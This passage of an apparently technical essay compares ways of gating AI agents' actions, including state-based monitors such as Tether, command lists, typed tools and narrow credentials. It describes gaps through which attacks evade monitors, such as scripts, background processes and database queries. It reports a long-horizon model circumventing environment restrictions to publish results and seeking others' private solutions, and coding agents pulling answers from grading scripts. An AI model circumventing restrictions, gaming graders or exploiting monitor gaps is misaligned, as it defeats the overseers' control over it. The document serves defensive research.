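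Pan and colleagues also found that attack success rose by less than half a percentage point when 10% of the scores were wrong at random. Random errors are a mild test, however, because they tend to cancel out over 200 samples. A scorer that does not recognise a certain kind of harm will make the same error in every sample.

### Unsafe states that do transfer

Some unsafe states can be listed for an office agent almost as well as forbidden squares can for a robot. Two examples are "the protected database has changed" and "the agent has spent more than $500 today". A program can check the first against a saved copy and the second against the payment records. In both cases, the engineer sets the limit in advance, the program reads a record that the agent cannot edit, and the verdict does not depend on what the user asked for. The database can refuse all changes and the payment system can refuse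 any purchase that would exceed the cap, so early warning is unnecessary.

An engineer can sometimes create these conditions by deciding that authorisation will not count. Anthropic does this with "hard denies", under which the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. This blocks some legitimate requests, but the classifier no longer has to interpret what the user meant. It still has to recognise a secret, whereas enforcing a spending cap doesn't require interpreting meaning.

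Making outcomes reversible can shorten the list further. Anthropic lets Claude edit files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, because developers can review those edits in the version history.

These limits cover only part of what can go wrong. An agent with a $500 daily cap can still pay a fraudster $400, and an agent that cannot change the customer database may still be able to email its contents to a stranger. But the cap does limit losses from spending to $15,000 over 30 days, even if the agent misunderstands every request.

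## Why lists of unsafe actions transfer poorly

A spending cap works because the payment system enforces it, whatever command the agent uses. For an agent with a command line, engineers often try to get similar protection by listing commands. In one example from UT Austin lecture slides, a coding agent may search files freely, must ask before sending code to a shared server, and may never run a command that begins with "sudo", which runs a program with administrator rights.

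A list of unsafe actions is easier to write than a list of bad outcomes, because an agent has a limited number of tools but can cause many kinds of harm with them. However, the list leaves out the situation in which the agent acts.

### What a list of actions leaves out

In the backup example, the only unsafe pair is (unprotected, delete). Removing the state from this pair leaves a list with one forbidden action, "delete". In Ray's terms, this list is sound but not transparent, because it also stops the agent from deleting a file that has a copy, so the agent can never free any disk space. If the engineer takes "delete" off the list, the empty list is transparent but no longer sound, because the agent can lose the file by deleting it while it is unprotected.

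A list of unsafe actions is correct in every state the agent can reach only if each action is unsafe in all of those states or in none of them. Few sets of unsafe state-action pairs meet this condition. For example, two actions and three states make six pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of unsafe pairs, and a list of actions can express only 2² = 4 of them.

Shields in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by making a separate list for every state. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, gives the learning agent a new list at each step.

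An engineer can sometimes include the missing information in the definition of the action. Baheri and Wei allow one tool to count as several actions, depending on its arguments, and require the state to record anything else that affects the outcome. "Delete in the temporary folder" and "delete in the live database" can then have different verdicts. But splitting actions this way works only for facts that the command contains, and a delete command does not show whether a copy of the data exists.

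### Commands whose text does not reveal their effect

On a command line, the action is a piece of text that may not show what will happen. A command such as "run report.py" can contact any server and read any file the agent can access, depending on what the script contains. According to the UT Austin slides, permission rules apply to the tool call but not to the processes it starts.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that its command rules match the text the agent writes. A rule against a command covers the form the agent usually writes, but the agent can often start the same program another way. The documentation therefore says such a rule is not "a security boundary around the program" and recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold however the agent words the command.

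The effects of a familiar command can depend on files that are not named in it. Git, a program that tracks versions of code, can run scripts stored in the current directory. Claude Code normally runs read-only git commands without asking for approval, but it does ask if the same command also changes to another directory.

### The same upload, first allowed and then refused

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example in which the text is perfectly clear but still does not settle the verdict. An agent may read a company's inventory file for local checks and may upload harmless status reports to an outside site, but it must not send the inventory there. It proposes three commands:

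1. Upload the report.
2. Copy the inventory over the report.
3. Upload the report.

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are exactly the same, so a list of unsafe actions must either block a legitimate upload or allow the inventory to leak.

Tether, a monitor for agents that use a command line, distinguishes the two uploads by giving every file a sensitivity label. In the simplest version, a file f has a label σ(f), which is either Public or Sensitive. The policy permits an upload to the outside site only if σ(f) is Public. Copying a file gives the destination the label of the source. The inventory starts as Sensitive and the report as Public:

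| Step | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | Public | Allowed | Public |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allowed | Sensitive |
| 3. Upload the report | Sensitive | Refused | Sensitive |

The labels record the state that the list of commands left out. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the label follows the data through both copies and Tether still blocks the upload. A report copied from a public template stays Public and can be uploaded. Unlike the sensitivity level that Dhodapkar and Pishori track, a label can also become less restrictive. Copying the public template over the report makes the report Public again.

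If each of 100 files has one of two labels, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible states. Nobody has to list them, because the rule can be applied by checking one file's label at a time. The labels form a monitor state, since they are enough to decide whether an upload breaks the rule but do not predict whether the agent will attempt one.

A monitor could keep a log of past events instead of labels, but its rules must then work out from the log where each file came from. Sistla and colleagues show that in Dogwood, a rule language from Amazon Web Services, each chain of copies needs its own pattern. If there are m ways to copy a file, covering chains of up to k copies takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. With three ways to copy, covering up to four copies takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and a chain of five copies matches none of them. A blanket rule against uploading any file written after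 the agent read the inventory would cover chains of every length, but it would also block the report copied from the public template.

Tether also keeps a label for the agent's context. If the contents of a sensitive file enter the context window, the context becomes Sensitive, and so does any file the agent then writes, because Tether cannot predict what the model will reuse. No update rule lowers the context's label again. Under the policy in the experiments, an agent that has read the inventory into its context can't upload anything to an outside site for the rest of the run, not even a public report. The order of the agent's tasks therefore matters, as it did with the two-state email rule.

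The initial labels also have to be correct. The experimental policy treats a file as public unless a rule assigns it another label, so a confidential file that nobody labelled can leave the company without breaking any rule.

### Finding out what a command does

To update the labels, Tether has to know that a command copied a file. It finds out by running the command before the results count:

1. Tether starts the command in a disposable layer on top of the real file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
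2. Tether records the command's *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write to it or connect to a network. A local proxy holds any outgoing network request.
3. Tether translates these calls into 11 general actions, such as read, copy, delete and upload.
4. A policy program checks the actions against the current labels.
5. If everything so far complies, the proxy forwards the held request. If the whole command complies, Tether applies the file changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them and leaves the labels as they were.

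This method works for a script as well as for a simple copy command, because both have to access files through the operating system.

System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not how it used the contents. If a script reads a.txt and then writes b.txt, Tether treats b.txt as containing information from a.txt, even if the script wrote only the date. Determining the true flow is undecidable in general. Overestimating it causes false alarms, and underestimating it could let a secret leak.

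Such false alarms often occur when the agent searches all folders for a word. The search program opens every file, including secret ones, so Tether has to treat the agent as having read them.

### Results and their scope

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software engineering in simulated production systems. In the harmless runs, the agent did only its assigned task. In the attack runs, it also pursued a harmful side task. For comparison, they tested a version of Anthropic's auto mode with Claude Sonnet 5 as the classifier, both with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions:

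| Monitor | Attack runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs blocked, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether blocked every attack, but auto mode with the same policy raised fewer false alarms on LinuxArena. Auto mode missed attacks inside scripts because the command line does not show what a script does.

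Some of Tether's 74 false alarms may have been justified. In 50 cases, the agent edited a protected system file that its task had not mentioned, and in seven it contacted an undeclared outside host. Whether those actions were acceptable depends on what the user had authorised. The other 17 false alarms came from commands that opened sensitive files, such as the search through all folders.

The 100% figure covers only attacks that Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues restricted the main test to runs in which every action ran in the foreground, the system could trace it, and the policy language could describe it. They left out three kinds of run:

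- Some attacks do harm only through content, such as malicious code written into a file that the agent has permission to edit. The system calls look the same as for honest code.
- Background processes can continue after Tether stops tracing the command that started them.
- Database queries can move data between tables without any file operation that reveals which data moved.

Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena would require a language model to inspect the content. They do not make clear what total these percentages refer to, so readers cannot combine them with the 344 attacks to get an overall detection rate. But if a quarter of all attacks were of this kind, a monitor that missed all of them and caught the rest would catch 75% of attacks.

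Tether can detect that an agent is starting a background process or connecting to a database, and a stricter policy can block both. That policy prevents attacks by those routes, but an agent whose job is to maintain a database cannot work under it.

The false-positive rates may also be higher in practice. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by testing it on traces from the benchmarks and removing unnecessary blocks, and they set the initial labels and permitted hosts for each task from its description. A company with new kinds of task would have to repeat this work and might get more false alarms at first. Attacks are also much rarer in real use than in the benchmarks. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack, then in 100,000 runs, at its overall false-positive rate of 4.7%, Tether would block about 4,700 harmless runs and 100 attacks, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

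The translation from system calls to actions can have gaps too. When Sistla and colleagues had another model try to defeat Tether, 40% of attacks succeeded against the first version and none against the third, after the researchers had fixed the gaps they found. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) states that, in general, a proof about a gate applies to the running system only if every consequential action goes through the gate and the gate's record of the situation is up to date. If an incident freezes software releases but nobody updates the record, the gate will still permit a release.

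### Harm spread over many steps

In the inventory example, the engineer knew that the relevant fact was where a file's contents came from. In longer runs, the engineer may not know beforehand which earlier steps will matter. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) notes that someone can split a harmful aim into requests and actions that each seem plausible, so the aim is apparent only over the full run.

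OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, OpenAI observed failures that its tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for another way to proceed.

In one run, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and published the results after trying for about an hour to get past the restrictions on its environment. In another run, the model was supposed to solve a problem but tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, and it kept trying after a check blocked its first attempt. OpenAI concluded that a sequence of steps can lead to an outcome nobody would have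 approved even when each step looks acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused access to the model and then added a monitor that reviews the whole run so far (OpenAI's term is "trajectory"). The monitor checks for signs that the model is bypassing a limit set by the user or the system. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs and turned the observed failures into new tests.

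When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and reviewers judged all the misses to be of low severity. This is only weak evidence of how well the monitor works, because OpenAI gives no detection or false alarm rates and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. One of the misses was a command to end every process the model had permission to end. The command timed out before taking effect, but if it had run, the damage would have depended on what else was running, which cannot be determined from the command alone.

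This kind of monitor has a harder task than Tether. Tether checks whether data with a certain label is about to leave, which depends on past events. OpenAI wants its monitor to predict what outcome the actions are leading to. Reading the whole run gives the monitor more evidence for that prediction, but something still has to judge which parts of the run matter.

Many guards that check one action at a time also read the history. The guard in *ToolSafe* (2026) checks each tool call before it runs, but its inputs include the user's request and the interaction so far. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full arguments of the call and notes on its effects. These guards in effect evaluate state-action pairs, with part of the transcript as the state. A fixed number of steps can still leave out the one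 that makes an action unsafe. Suppose an agent reads a salary file in step 1 and emails an outsider in step 25. A guard that receives only the latest 20 steps would not have the record of the agent reading the file.

### Small sets of tools with known effects

Defenders of action lists can reply that if an action's safety depends on the state, engineers can redesign the action to remove that dependence.

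For example, a tool could compare a file with its backup and delete the original only if they match, in one operation. As long as the backup lasts, calling this tool cannot lose the file, whatever the state, so the agent can use it freely. For the status reports, a tool could fill in a fixed template from public data and upload the result, without accepting a file from the agent. This tool could not send the inventory, but it would be useless for any report the template doesn't cover.

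*Typed tools* are functions with a fixed purpose and named arguments. Unlike a script, a tool that sends a message to a chat channel has a known kind of effect, but the message can still contain a secret. Typed tools therefore solve the problem of opaque commands, but whether a call is safe often still depends on the state.

They can also make an agent much less capable. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, compared typed tools with bash, a general command line, using the same models and tasks. TheAgentCompany simulates work at a software company, and APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and corporate law. In a third setup, the model could write programs, but these could act only through the typed tools:

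| Benchmark and model | Typed tools only | Programs limited to typed tools | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 52.9% | 69.4% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 45.1% | 67.1% |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 40.1% | 48.5% |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% |

The scores measure how much of each task the agent completed. The command line raised them by 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points on TheAgentCompany and by 4.8 to 7.4 points on APEX-Agents, while using 19% to 72% less text. The gap was largest in software engineering and about zero in corporate law. A law firm would therefore lose less performance by restricting its agents than a software company would.

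Some of this loss may come from the particular tools. Mak and colleagues wrote the 60 tools for TheAgentCompany themselves, and APEX-Agents supplied 20. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), which compared command lines with existing sets of 7 to 83 tools, acknowledges that a more complete set could narrow the gap. But the engineer would have more effects to check with a larger set.

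The command line raised scores but also brought risks. During development, agents with a command line sometimes extracted answers from the grading scripts instead of doing the work, and Mak and colleagues had to block this before the reported runs. They recommend the command line where an organisation can isolate whatever the agent runs, and they recommend programs limited to typed tools where security or compliance rules require a fixed set of actions.

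Adding typed tools provides little protection if the command line remains available. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), agents used typed tools exclusively in 6 of 21 runs that had them. An engineer who relies on typed tools for safety has to remove the other ways an agent can act.

### Permission by exception

An engineer can also list the actions an agent may take, and block everything else or refer it to a person. This is safer when the engineer forgets something, because leaving a harmless command off the list only causes an interruption, whereas a list of forbidden actions permits any harmful command the engineer forgot to include.

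A list of permitted actions works only if every action on it is safe in every state. Sistla and colleagues wrote permission lists for the inventory example in two existing policy systems, Cedar and OpenShell. Both lists allowed the upload when the file held the report, and still allowed it after the inventory had replaced the report.

The interruptions can be frequent, though figures are scarce. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes Claude Code asking for the fourteenth time, in the middle of a software release, to run the same command for reading logs. He first tried permitting commands one by one, but this failed for commands with several parts, so he permitted all commands except those on a list of forbidden ones. This is one person's experience, but it shows how annoyance can lead a user from a list of permitted commands back to a less safe list of forbidden ones. Frequent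 requests may also make approval a weaker safeguard, since Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

Blocking everything unfamiliar avoids the requests but can rule out most of what an agent might do. In Baheri and Wei's sandbox, such a rule forbade 80.2% of combinations of state and action.

### Narrow credentials

Another option is to restrict the account or key that the agent uses. If a database account has read-only access, the database rejects every change, however the agent words the command and whichever script sends it.

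*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several places where an engineer can narrow permissions, including the tools the agent can see, the arguments it can use, the data a tool returns and the authority it can pass to another agent. Some systems adjust these limits during a run. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) gives the examples of AgenTRIM, which limits the tools available at each step, and MiniScope, which limits the agent's authority to its task. Their lists of permitted actions change with the situation, so the lists again depend on a state.

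Giving an agent broad access and asking it to be careful works less well. According to *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), agents commonly choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and do so more often after a temporary failure. Prompt instructions helped only to a limited extent after such failures.

An agent with narrow credentials sometimes lacks a permission it needs, as happened in 11% to 21% of tasks in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems and argues that tests should count wrongly denied requests and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks.

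In the inventory example, both uploads need the same credential, so restricting access to the outside site cannot block one and allow the other. An engineer could instead give the agent an account that cannot read the inventory. The copy in step 2 would then fail, and the agent could upload the report any number of times, but it could no longer do the local checks that the user gave it the file for.
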